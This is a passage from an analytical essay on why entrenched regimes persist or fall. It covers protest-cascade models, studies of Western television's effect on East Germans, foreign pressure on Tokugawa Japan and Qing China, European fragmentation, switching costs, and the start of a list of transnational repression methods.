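S is the share of support the person expects the opposition to have, with influential people counting for more. F and f are the rewards of siding with the opposition and with the government, and each grows as that side gets bigger. x measures how much the person privately wants change, from 0 to 1. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater when public and private views are closer. The model leaves out the benefits of the revolution itself, because one person's choice hardly affects whether it happens.

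In one of Kuran's examples, everyone supports the government in public. If people expect more than 20% to back the opposition, the keenest switch sides, their example brings over the less keen, and support for the opposition climbs to 100%. If they expect less than 20%, that support falls back to zero. An observer who saw only public behaviour couldn't tell this country from one where people really liked their rulers.

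In this model, a change in what people privately want can prepare a revolution but can't start one, because nobody wants to go first. A change in what they expect others to do can start one if enough of them already want it. Kuran mentions that television might change private wishes by making people more aware of how other societies are governed. So comparison with other societies would prepare a revolution that demonstration would then start.

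Small differences in people's willingness to act can decide whether a protest spreads. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, traces this idea to Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling, whose models give each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten workers have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first goes on strike and nobody follows. If the threshold of one of the workers at 2 drops to 1, all ten end up on strike. News that strikers in the next town have won could be enough to lower that worker's threshold.

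The political scientist Susanne Lohmann focuses more on what people learn from watching a crowd. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, she interprets 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 as revealing what people had privately known about the regime. On her account, a crowd has more effect if it is larger than people expected. Who turns up also matters. Lifelong dissidents will protest whatever happens, so onlookers learn more about how bad things are from a march by people with moderate views.

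Lohmann's later essay *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) works through an example with ten people, each of whom would gain 1 from a change of regime. The regime changes if at least three of them revolt. Each person would lose a random amount between 0 and 1 by taking part, and only they know how much. They take part if this loss is less than the chance that their participation will decide the outcome. Three patterns of behaviour can then sustain themselves, and her figures imply that the revolt's chance of success differs greatly between them.

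| Chance that each person takes part | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 28% | 57% |

The ten people have the same grievances and face the same risks in every row. Only their expectations of each other differ between rows, and news from abroad can change those expectations.

In 1989 communist rule gave way in Poland and Hungary, then in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania, all within about six months. Kuran applied his theory to these events in *Now out of Never* (1991). For *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990 and found that events and reforms in neighbouring countries had encouraged people to act. Lohmann distrusts such answers because the respondents already knew that the revolution had succeeded. Opp replied that researchers can still learn much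 more about what protesters thought from surveys than from her formal model.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 spread in a similar way. The American Prospect (2012) attributes both waves largely to demonstration effects, unlike the "color revolutions" of 1996 to 2005, in which opposition parties used a common set of electoral tactics. A study of daily media reports, described in the GDELT Project's *Diffusion Of Protests In The Arab Spring*, found that protests in one country increased in the week or two after protests in others, especially between countries that traded a lot with each other.

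Protest spread much more easily than success did. Tunisia became a democracy for a time, but Egypt had a military coup and Syria a civil war. Slantchev and Matush (2016), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, object that theories of this kind leave out the government, which could disperse the first small crowd before it attracted a larger one. East Europeans had protested before, but in 1989, to Slantchev and Matush's surprise, governments with large and apparently loyal security forces mostly chose not to use them. They suggest that a ruler who can't deter committed opponents may do better to let people protest and gamble that the danger will bring the regime's supporters out to defend it, as rulers did unsuccessfully in 1989.

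Mark Kramer's *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* gives a simpler explanation, that Soviet policy had changed while popular opposition was no deeper than in earlier crises. If so, the most useful thing East Germans learned from Poland and Hungary was that Moscow would let a communist government fall. They also had a discouraging example from China, where the army had killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, while clearing protesters from Beijing in June 1989. East Germany's parliament had passed a resolution supporting the Chinese government.

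A rebellion abroad can inspire people to revolt even if the other country is no freer or richer than their own. In 1848, revolutions spread across Europe from one monarchy to the next. So in a world made up entirely of similar tyrannies, like Orwell's, comparison with better lives abroad could no longer drive change, but one revolt could still set off others if news crossed borders.

### Why Western television may have calmed East Germans

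Comparison with life abroad should have had its strongest effect in East Germany. West Germans spoke the same language and were much richer, and 85% to 90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television, which covered East German politics in detail. The political scientist Laurence Whitehead wrote that Western messages had influenced East Germans so powerfully that democratization became "unavoidable".

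Hills and distance from the transmitters cut off most of the Dresden district, in the southeast, and part of the northeast from West German television, which makes it possible to test its effect. About a tenth of East Germans lived there, and the Dresden area became known as the "valley of the clueless". Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used a formerly secret survey that an East German research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. It covered 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from Dresden and seven other districts.

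Comparing viewers directly with non-viewers could be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places. In the Dresden district 64% of respondents never watched West German television and 5% watched it every day. In the other districts 2% never watched and 65% watched every day. If the districts were otherwise alike, the effect of watching is

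(difference in average attitude between districts) ÷ (difference in the share who watch at all).

Television's estimated effect on attachment to East Germany is an increase of 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, roughly what results from dividing the gap of about 0.13 between districts by the 62-percentage-point gap in viewing. Viewers were also more likely to say they believed in Marxism-Leninism and that the state exercised power in line with their own views. After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimate that television raised support for the regime by about a fifth to a quarter of a point on each question, or 11% to 15% by their calculation.

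They think the main reason is escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and Western entertainment made the evenings more bearable. Viewers rated their satisfaction with their leisure 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. Reports of Western crime and unemployment may also have put some people off the West, since viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but that effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

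Applications to emigrate are consistent with the survey. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, against an average of about 7.5 across the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception averaged 6.0 a year between 1985 and 1988, and counties with at least partial reception averaged 2.8. But that comparison covers only 16 counties, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

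The government gradually came to the same view. After it built the Wall, party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. By the 1980s, people who couldn't get a Western signal were complaining to officials. When residents of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials asked the state to let them keep it, reporting that people had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. In August 1988 the party leadership legalized nearly all private dishes.

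The study covers only young people, so its results may not generalize. The Dresden district might also have been unhappier for other reasons, though Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual about it in data on housing, jobs, pollution and crime, or in its votes in 1946, before television arrived. East Germans changed counties only about once in a lifetime, so discontented viewers hadn't simply moved away. A 1984 survey gave similar results, including for Greifswald, a northeastern town that also mostly lacked reception.

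Resentment is harder to rule out. People in Dresden were missing something nearly everyone else in the country had, and the study may have measured their annoyance as much as other people's contentment. If so, foreign television might not calm a country where nobody had watched it before. People in Dresden also knew from relatives' visits and letters that West Germany was richer. The study therefore measures the effect of adding television to what people already knew, not how East Germans would have felt if they had known nothing about the West.

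What East Germans bought after reunification gives some idea of what they had absorbed from Western television. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni compared household spending in areas that had and hadn't received Western broadcasts, expecting any effect to be largest for the goods West German television had advertised most. For each extra minute a day that a type of product was advertised in the 1980s, households in areas with reception later spent 1.5% more on it than households in areas without. Total spending was about the same, and the difference in what people bought had disappeared by 1998.

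So people paid attention to Western television, and it influenced their tastes for several years. But there is little sign that it made them want to consume more overall, as one might expect if decades of looking at Western shops had made them feel deprived.

### Television in the autumn of 1989

Even if Western television calmed East Germans in ordinary years, it could still have spread protest once a crisis began. East German television first ignored the demonstrations and then blamed them on a few "antisocial thugs", while Western channels showed the demonstrations to anyone with a signal. If Kuran and Lohmann are right about how protest spreads, places that received Western television should have joined in sooner than places that didn't.

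Kern tested this by matching counties without reception to similar counties with it. He found no significant difference in how protest spread, as The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports. He later repeated the test with Charles Crabtree and David Darmofal, using a model of how television signals travel over terrain and police records of 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) reports that, after they adjusted for more than 20 differences between counties, access to Western television made no detectable difference to protest, even before the Wall fell, when reliable news was scarcer.

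These results count against the idea that people needed to see protests on their own screens before joining in. Dresden had little Western television, but thousands of people clashed with police around its main station in early October as trains carrying refugees passed through. The results are weaker evidence on whether television mattered to the country as a whole. On 9 October two activists secretly filmed the march in Leipzig from a church tower, and Western channels showed the pictures the next day. Viewers could tell friends and relatives in Dresden by telephone or at work, so the effect could reach places with no reception.

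On 9 November television helped bring out the crowds that overwhelmed the border. According to *Medialization in Opposing Systems* (2019), West German news announced that the gates in the Wall were "wide open" while guards were still keeping them shut. East Berliners who saw this went to the checkpoints and demanded to cross, thinking others had already crossed. A comparison of counties wouldn't detect this effect of television.

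Western news could also show people that their government was lying. In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2020) studied weekly audience ratings of East German state television alongside the daily content of West German news. In the weeks before the revolution, state television suppressed or falsified news about the thousands of people leaving the country. Viewers who could check it against Western reports disapproved of it more, and Gläßel and Paula conclude that the exposed censorship fuelled public outrage.

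This doesn't contradict Kern and Hainmueller, whose survey ended in February 1989, before the mass flight. Western entertainment could make ordinary life easier for years, and Western news could then make one lie infuriating, because everyone knew somebody who had left. But disapproving of a news programme didn't necessarily lead people to demonstrate, and there wasn't more protest in places that received Western television.

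### Soviet radio audiences and Chinese students

Radio reached much more of the Soviet bloc than West German television did. R. Eugene Parta's *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (2007) draws on interviews with more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad. He estimates that about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western stations each week in the 1980s, and that listeners held more liberal views than non-listeners. But the Soviet government chose who could travel, and people with liberal views had more reason to tune in, so the interviews can't show that radio changed anyone's views.

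The Soviet government also spent heavily on jamming the broadcasts. This shows that its leaders thought the broadcasts worked, but doesn't prove they were right. East German leaders had once thought the same about television.

The East German uprising of June 1953 provides a stronger test of radio's effect on protest. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018), in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared towns with strong and weak reception of RIAS, an American-run station in West Berlin. They found no evidence that its broadcasts spread the revolt, although both sides in the Cold War credited the station with doing so. The uprising spread across the country within hours, and their results suggest that people were more likely to hear about it from friends, relatives and colleagues than from the radio.

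In a controlled experiment in China, described in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang offered university students in Beijing free software for getting past the government's block on foreign websites and followed them for 18 months. About half of the students offered the software never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked news sites.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news for a few months, partly with prizes for quiz answers they could find there. These students kept reading after the prizes stopped. They learned about censored events, trusted the government less, and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. Their roommates learned a little from them. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship could survive even if a great many people had access to the uncensored internet, because so few would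 look for political news or pass it on.

Haifeng Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh found almost the opposite effect in *Information from Abroad* (2019). They let Chinese internet users choose among foreign media articles about life in other countries. Those who chose the more positive articles tended to be pro-Western and critical of China to begin with, but reading the articles improved their opinion of China. Huang and Yeh's explanation is that rumours on the Chinese internet make foreign countries sound better than they are, and that serious journalism corrects this.

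The two experiments probably had different results because the participants read different things. Chen and Yang's students became less loyal after learning what their own government had hidden. Huang and Yeh's readers learned more about conditions abroad, and critics of the regime became less critical. In Germany, too, comparison with life abroad did the regime little harm, while exposure of a false official story did more. A government could therefore allow foreign films and shopping sites and block only news about itself, which is roughly what China does.

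The real difference in living standards limits this strategy. Chinese incomes had been growing quickly for decades when Huang and Yeh ran their experiment, but an accurate account of South Korea is unlikely to improve a hungry North Korean's opinion of their own country.

### Officials who have seen the West

None of these studies tests Caplan's totalitarian dilemma, which concerns what foreign contact does to future leaders. Several important Soviet reformers had seen the West for themselves. Alexander Yakovlev, who designed many of Gorbachev's reforms, had studied at Columbia University and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that after visiting Western Europe in the 1970s he kept wondering why people lived worse at home.

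But other leaders went home from the West and ruled as tyrants. Pol Pot became a communist as a student in Paris, Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London before he ruled Syria, and Kim Jong-un went to school in Switzerland. A leader who inherits a dictatorship may understand that people live better abroad and that he personally would lose everything if his country changed.

In a more systematic study, *Who Democratizes?* (2017), Thomas Gift and Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders educated at Western universities were more likely than others to democratize their countries. This supports Caplan, though the regimes that let their future leaders study in the West may have been less rigid to begin with. The most closed regimes, which matter most for lock-in, provide few cases.

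In a 2021 Econlib post, Caplan called growing knowledge of the West a minor reason that Soviet leaders lost confidence, which gives foreign influence a smaller role than his dilemma might suggest. He thinks it mattered more that Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and let many former prisoners back into the party, and he observes that rulers who want to keep power should keep the disillusioned far away from it. Party members who learned what Stalin had done could lose their faith without seeing life in the West. The same could happen under a world government, as long as records or witnesses of its crimes survived.

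### North Korea and the broadcasters since 2025

North Korea is much less tolerant of foreign entertainment than East Germany was in its later years. Under a law passed in December 2020, people who watch or keep South Korean films, dramas or music can get up to 15 years of forced labour, and people who distribute them can be executed. A 2023 law made it a crime to talk like a South Korean. In September 2025, after interviewing more than 300 people who had left the country, the UN human rights office reported that surveillance had grown over the previous decade and that the state had executed people for distributing foreign media.

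East Germany's leaders eventually tolerated Western television because their people already knew that West Germany was richer. But North Korea's rulers have told their people for decades that South Koreans are poor and oppressed, so viewers who see an ordinary kitchen in a South Korean romantic drama can tell that they were lied to. Viewers also have to buy smuggled memory sticks and trust each other not to inform, which creates the kind of private network that the regime tries to prevent.

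Foreign dramas have reached many North Koreans anyway. In a South Korean government survey of people who had escaped, more than 80% of those who left between 2016 and 2020 said they had watched foreign videos. People who escape are probably more interested in the outside world than people who stay, so the figure for the whole population is likely lower. Nobody can run a survey inside the country to learn whether the dramas make viewers rebellious or, as in East Germany, make their evenings more bearable. No large protest movement has appeared, but in Kuran's model that would be the case whether or not people had privately turned against the regime.

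Foreign governments have cut back their broadcasts. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency that oversees Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia to reduce its work to the minimum the law required. Voice of America put almost all its staff on leave, and several of the cuts led to lawsuits. Radio Free Asia suspended its news operations at the end of October 2025 and resumed some broadcasts to China early in 2026. South Korea's new government turned off the loudspeakers on its northern border in June 2025, and its intelligence service stopped broadcasting to the North soon afterwards. Martyn Williams, who follows North Korean media for the website 38 North, calculated that summer that foreign broadcasting to the country had fallen by about 80%.

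The German studies suggest that these cuts won't make closed regimes noticeably more secure in a quiet year. The loss could matter more in a crisis, when people want to know what their government is hiding and whether neighbouring regimes have survived. Broadcasters might not be able to make up for it by going back on air then. Chen and Yang's students rarely looked for foreign news until somebody gave them a reason to, and in North Korea, where searching for a new station is dangerous, people would have to do it during the crisis.

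## Do rival states and firms force entrenched arrangements to change?

Foreign rivals have broken up many entrenched orders, but they mostly force the kind of change that helps a country compete. A government that fears invasion may build railways and schools without giving its people a say in its decisions. A regime with a powerful protector, or with weapons that deter attack, can often avoid changing at all.

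Rivals can change an order without conquering it. Sometimes rulers see a neighbour conquered and reform in time to avoid the same fate. Even without a threat of invasion, an order can gradually lose the taxpayers, investors or customers it depends on.

### Why rulers block change

Many rulers have tried to keep industry out of their countries, even though a richer country would bring them more tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that such rulers are afraid of being replaced. New industries enrich people who may want power for themselves, and they bring discontented workers together in cities. Those who gain from industry can't buy the ruler's consent, because nobody can credibly promise to keep paying a ruler who has lost power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) credits a series of papers by the two economists and Simon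 Johnson, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, with helping to explain why countries do or don't adopt institutions that promote growth.

In their model, a reform multiplies output by α, and the ruler decides whether to allow it. People then decide whether to replace the ruler. The ruler's chance of staying in power is

- ½ + μ with the reform
- ½ + γμ − (α − 1) without it

with neither allowed to fall below 0 or rise above 1. Here μ measures how entrenched the ruler is, and γ measures how much more secure the ruler's position is if nothing changes. The last term reflects people's greater readiness to remove a ruler who denies them the gains from reform. The ruler allows the reform if α times the chance of surviving it is at least as large as the chance of surviving without it.

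Suppose the reform would raise output by 10% (α = 1.1) and γ is 2. For the last column of the table, suppose also that a foreign enemy has a 50% chance of invading successfully if the ruler blocks the reform, and 45% if the reform goes ahead and makes the country richer and stronger.

| Entrenchment (μ) | Chance of staying in power with reform | Chance without reform | Choice with no foreign enemy | Choice with a foreign enemy |
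|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | reform | reform |
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% | block | reform |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | block | block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | reform | reform |

Weak rulers reform because they will probably fall otherwise, completely secure rulers reform because they have nothing to fear, and rulers in between block reform. The foreign enemy leads the ruler at 0.2 to reform but not the one at 0.3. In this example, even a stronger enemy wouldn't persuade the ruler at 0.3, because reform would still improve the chance of escaping invasion by only a tenth, too little to make up for the danger at home.

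Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the nineteenth century. Tsar Nicholas I built hardly any railways because his government feared industry might lead to political change. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, his successor built railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. The fears proved justified, since the new industrial cities were at the centre of the 1905 revolution. In Austria, Emperor Francis refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Policy there changed decisively only after the revolutions of 1848, so the pressure came mainly from Austria's own subjects.

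These readings are speculative, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge. Nobody has measured how entrenched Nicholas was, so it is easy to decide afterwards that any ruler who blocked reform was in the middle of the range. The Russian case is still good evidence for the main claim, because the policy changed so soon after the defeat.

### Japan before and after 1853

Japan is a common example of an order that outsiders forced to change. The usual version comes from Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun*, in which the Japanese stop using firearms in the seventeenth century and return to the sword. *A Giant Step Back* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979) recounts that Perrin took this as proof that people can control a technology after inventing it. When the American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw that they couldn't defend the country with medieval weapons.

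Japanese historians reject much of this story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarizes their findings, including several surviving gun counts. In one part of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had only 200. Villagers used guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. The authorities did restrict weapons, but they were mostly concerned with who could carry swords in public, because swords distinguished warriors from everyone else.

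Gun production did fall steeply in the late seventeenth century, though, and the flintlock, which had reached Japan by 1643, never replaced the older matchlock. The case suggests that a country without serious enemies can stop improving its weapons for two centuries, but it doesn't show that a society gave up a useful technology.

The order that lasted those two centuries was the Tokugawa shogunate. The shogun, the most powerful lord, ruled only about 15% of Japan directly (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018, *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*). Some 260 local lords ruled the rest, with their own armies and taxes. The shogunate banned Christianity, forbade Japanese ships to go abroad, and let only Chinese and Dutch ships trade at Nagasaki. These rules were fairly easy to enforce while no foreign power was trying to get in.

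In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed an American squadron into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open up or risk war. The shogunate gave way and over the next few years signed treaties that took away its right to set tariffs or to try foreigners in its courts. Its weakness angered many lords. Western ships bombarded two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu, in the 1860s, and in 1868 those two led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name.

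The new leaders had fought as enemies of the West, but once in power they copied it. Their slogan, according to the National Library of Australia's *The final act and the restoration*, was "Enrich the Country, Strengthen the Military". They abolished the domains and, between 1871 and 1873, introduced a new currency, a land tax, public schools and conscription. Macmillan's *The Meiji Restoration* traces conscription to a visit several of them made to France during the Franco-Prussian War. They saw French citizens helping to defend Paris, and remembered how indifferent most Japanese peasants had been to the fighting in 1868.

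Many Japanese people hated these reforms. Peasants revolted in 1873 and 1874, some because of a rumour that the government was draining people's blood and sending it along the new telegraph wires for foreigners to drink. Samurai rebelled over the loss of their stipends and their right to wear swords. The government crushed all these revolts, ending with the Satsuma Rebellion in 1877.

The foreign threat changed almost everything about how Japan was organized, but a small group still ran it. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the new constitution reserved most of the upper house for the elite and gave the military sweeping powers. The Tokugawa leaders had begun to modernize before they fell, and Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* traces many foundations of the later reforms to their period. So Perry's arrival probably affected the speed of change more than its direction.

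A foreign army later came closer to doing what Perrin thought the Tokugawa had done. After Japan's surrender in 1945, the American-led occupation ordered the government to collect civilians' weapons. Enomoto reports that by the end of March 1946 it had taken nearly 900,000 swords and more than 380,000 hunting rifles. Japan's strict gun laws date from then.

### How the same threat weakened China

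China had met the Western powers earlier than Japan, losing the Opium War to Britain in 1842, but it reformed much less. From the 1860s the government built arsenals, shipyards and military academies but left most of its institutions unchanged. Hardliners called the reformers traitors. In 1877 the authorities tore up the country's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line, amid unrest among people living nearby. The court announced reforms like Japan's only in the early 1900s, after further defeats. They included provincial assemblies, which helped the provinces declare independence in 1911 and bring down the dynasty.

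Koyama and colleagues think China's size made the difference. Japan was small enough for one government to organize its entire defence, so centralizing made the country both safer and easier to reform. China faced Russia on its land frontier and European navies on its coast, and its officials disagreed about which to deal with first. The court needed strong provincial governments to respond quickly, but it feared them, with good reason. Smaller and weaker states, such as Korea and Vietnam, lost their independence.

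No old regime in these four countries survived the pressure intact. But it produced a strong new state in Japan, decades of disorder in China and foreign rule in the other two. Reformers who welcome outside pressure on an entrenched order can't count on Japan's result.

### Divided Europe and unified China

Many historians think that Europe's division into rival states helps explain why modern science and industry began there. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that having many states protected Europe from any one ruler's mistakes. Portugal turned Columbus down, so he went to Spain. When the Chinese court ended Admiral Zheng He's voyages in the 1430s, his captains had no other Chinese government to approach.

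Joel Mokyr emphasizes thinkers who escaped persecution by moving. John Locke fled England for the Dutch Republic in 1683, returned after the revolution of 1688, and then published his most important books. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's great advantage was that nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. If they are right, Europe's political division kept local lock-in from spreading. A king could ban a book or a machine in his own country, but his neighbours could go on using it, and he might later need it to keep up with them.

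*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) attributes China's unity and Europe's division to where their enemies came from. China's worst invasions came from the grasslands to its north. Europe faced smaller threats from Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose defending a frontier takes a strength of 10, a government's strength falls by 1 for every 100 kilometres from its base, and its costs equal the square of its strength at the base. A territory 2,000 kilometres wide has enemies at both ends. One government based in the middle needs a strength of 20 to have 10 left at each frontier, which costs 400. Two governments, each based at its own frontier, pay 100 each, or 200 in total.

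If there is only one enemy, a single government can move its base to that frontier and pay 100 out of the whole territory's taxes. If the territory were split in two, the frontier state would have to raise the same 100 from half as many taxpayers. So one severe threat favours an empire with its capital, like Beijing, near the danger, while threats from several sides favour several states.

The Chinese record fits this fairly well. Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run, and China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade. But "unified China" is an exaggeration, since a single authority ruled it for only 1,008 of the 1,800 years after AD 0.

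China was also often open to new ideas. Under the Tang dynasty, which ruled a unified empire from the seventh century, the capital had many foreign merchants and Christian, Zoroastrian and Buddhist places of worship. The Song dynasty, from the tenth century, had paper money, printed books and gunpowder weapons. The Song competed with powerful neighbours, so they may support the argument about rivalry. The Tang are harder to reconcile with it, and their openness shows that rulers who can stop innovation throughout a unified empire don't always do so.

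Another objection is that division brought Europe constant war and higher taxes. Ko and colleagues accept this, and expect a unified China to have grown faster than Europe in peacetime. But China's wars, though less frequent, were often deadlier, because a whole empire could collapse at once. By very rough estimates, five wars in China before 1750 killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. Division made disasters more common in Europe but helped keep them from spreading across the whole continent.

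The biggest problem is that this is a single comparison between two regions that differed in many other ways. India was divided for most of its history and had no industrial revolution of its own. Europe already had 114 independent states by 1300, more than four centuries before Britain began to industrialize. Mokyr answers that division worked in Europe because its scholars also shared a culture and could read each other's work across borders. That is plausible, but it means rivalry alone wasn't enough.

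### Competition within a country

Governments inside one country can compete too. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that people move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best. His model assumes that people know what each town offers, can move freely, and don't have to worry about finding a job there. Few people meet all these conditions, and those who do tend to be well off.

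In the 1990s, Yingyi Qian and Barry Weingast applied a similar idea to China. After 1978 the central government let provinces and towns run much of their own economic policy and keep more of the revenue. Local officials then had to compete for investment, and a town that protected a failing factory could lose business to another town. Qian and Weingast thought this competition made the reforms harder to reverse, because officials who had profited from them would resist a reversal. They thought the competition would work only if localities couldn't block each other's goods or expect the central government to cover their losses.

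This competition greatly changed China's economy without weakening the Communist Party's hold on power. Towns could compete to attract factories, but they could not choose to hold free elections. In 1994 the central government also changed the rules to take back a large share of tax revenue.

Competition for investment can also harm public services. A government that wants to attract companies and wealthy residents has a reason to cut their taxes and to spend less on people who cost it money. David Figlio, Van Kolpin and William Reid found in 1999 that American states tended to follow their neighbours when setting welfare benefits, and responded more strongly to neighbours' cuts than to their increases. In 2012 Kansas sharply reduced income taxes to attract business. The promised boom didn't come, and some school districts ended the 2015 school year early to save money. Legislators reversed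 most of the tax cuts in 2017, so a policy that competition had encouraged was corrected through voice.

Losing residents does not always undo an entrenched local order either. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970, and some employers there became desperate to keep their Black workers. But legal segregation lasted until a mass protest movement and the federal government ended it in the 1960s.

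### Customers who can't easily leave

Customers can leave a firm without moving house, so firms should be easier to discipline than governments. But *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, by Farrell and Klemperer, explains why customers may stay with a worse product. They may face switching costs, such as learning a new system or moving their files. There may also be a network effect, where a product is more useful when others use it, as with the QWERTY keyboard.

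Suppose everyone in an office would gain $30 a year if they all switched to a new messaging service, but anyone who switched alone would lose $100 a year because colleagues could no longer reach them. Nobody wants to go first, so to win them over, a rival has to offer a much better service or attract a whole group at once.

Firms know this, so they compete hard for new customers with low introductory prices, then charge more once those customers are stuck. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this early competition can sometimes make up for the lack of competition later, but they think incompatible products more often weaken competition and favour established firms. Switching costs can help small entrants, because a big firm may prefer charging its existing customers high prices to fighting over new ones. But switching costs discourage entrants that would try to take those existing customers.

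BlackBerry, for example, had these advantages and lost anyway. In 2009 it sold about a fifth of the world's smartphones. Companies had built their email around its servers, and its messaging service worked only on its own phones. Apple, a maker of computers and music players, had entered the market two years earlier with a phone that was mainly a small computer. Employees bought iPhones for themselves and then asked to use them at work, and software developers wrote apps for Apple and Google instead. By the end of 2016 BlackBerry's share was below 0.1%.

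Apple offered a phone different enough from the BlackBerry to be worth the trouble of switching, so it didn't have to persuade people that it had made a better BlackBerry. It could also fund the phone with profits from its other businesses. But the market is still hard to enter. Nearly all smartphones run Apple's or Google's software, and a newcomer would have to persuade developers to write for a third system that has no users.

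A failing firm is also more likely to disappear than a failing state. BlackBerry couldn't stop its customers from leaving or keep out Apple's phones, and it had to stop making its own when too few people bought them. A government that loses its biggest taxpayers still has its territory, its police and the people who stay.

### Regimes that rivals have hardened or protected

North Korea lost its Soviet subsidies when the Soviet Union collapsed. The famine that followed in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. The regime responded by giving the army first claim on resources and continuing to develop nuclear weapons.

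In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign threat encourages reform only because reform makes the country harder to invade. Nuclear weapons make North Korea harder to invade without creating a class of rich merchants or letting anyone travel, and a foreign protector has the same effect. A ruler with either one faces the same choice as a ruler with no foreign enemy, and can go on blocking reform if he fears its consequences at home.

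North Korea also has a protector in China, which accounts for the great majority of its trade and supplies most of its fuel. China does this partly because it doesn't want a united Korea allied with the United States on its border. So rivalry between two great powers helps preserve one of the world's most rigid regimes. Such support was common during the Cold War. The United States supported Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) for over thirty years, largely because he opposed communism. It lost interest in him when the Cold War ended, and rebels overthrew him in 1997.

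Foreign enemies can also strengthen a regime. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that governments born in violent revolutions often last because they provoke attacks early on, and those that survive emerge with loyal armies, united leaders and few organized opponents. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Iran's new rulers built up the Revolutionary Guards to fight the war and crushed their domestic rivals while it lasted. In Cuba, Fidel Castro used American hostility to explain shortages and to justify treating critics as enemy agents.

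Levitsky and Way's cases may make foreign hostility look more helpful to dictators than it is, because many young regimes that provoked their neighbours didn't survive. The Khmer Rouge, for example, attacked Vietnam, which later invaded and ended their rule.

Protection lasts only as long as the protector can and will provide it. Bashar al-Assad nearly lost Syria's civil war before Russia began bombing his opponents in 2015, and he also depended on Iran and on Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports. He made few concessions and by 2020 seemed to have won. In late November 2024, with Russia busy fighting in Ukraine and Hezbollah badly weakened by its war with Israel, rebels attacked again. Syria's army hardly fought, and within two weeks Assad fled to Moscow, ending more than fifty years of his family's rule.

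## Can governments reach the people who leave?

Emigrants can help undermine a regime only if they dare to speak, and many governments try to stop them. Transnational repression is a government's attempt to silence, control or punish its emigrants, exiles and diaspora. At least 54 governments have done this since 2014. They seldom manage to hurt emigrants in rich democracies, but they can frighten many into silence by threatening relatives at home. AI makes critics easier to find but adds much less to a government's power to punish them.

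### Methods

A government can use several methods against the same person:

- Killing: in 2018 Saudi officials murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in their country's consulate in Istanbul.
- Abduction: in November 2024 Ugandan agents, with help from the Kenyan authorities, seized the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Kenya and took him home to face a treason trial.
- Unlawful deportation: in February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China, though other countries had offered to take them.
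- Abuse of Interpol: a government asks Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of 196 countries, to list a critic as a wanted criminal. Police elsewhere may then arrest the critic at a border.
- Passport denial: a consulate refuses to renew a passport, so its owner can't travel.
- Threats to relatives: the police visit an emigrant's parents or brothers and tell them to make the emigrant stop.
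- Spyware and online harassment: agents read what is on a critic's phone, or flood the critic with abuse and threats.

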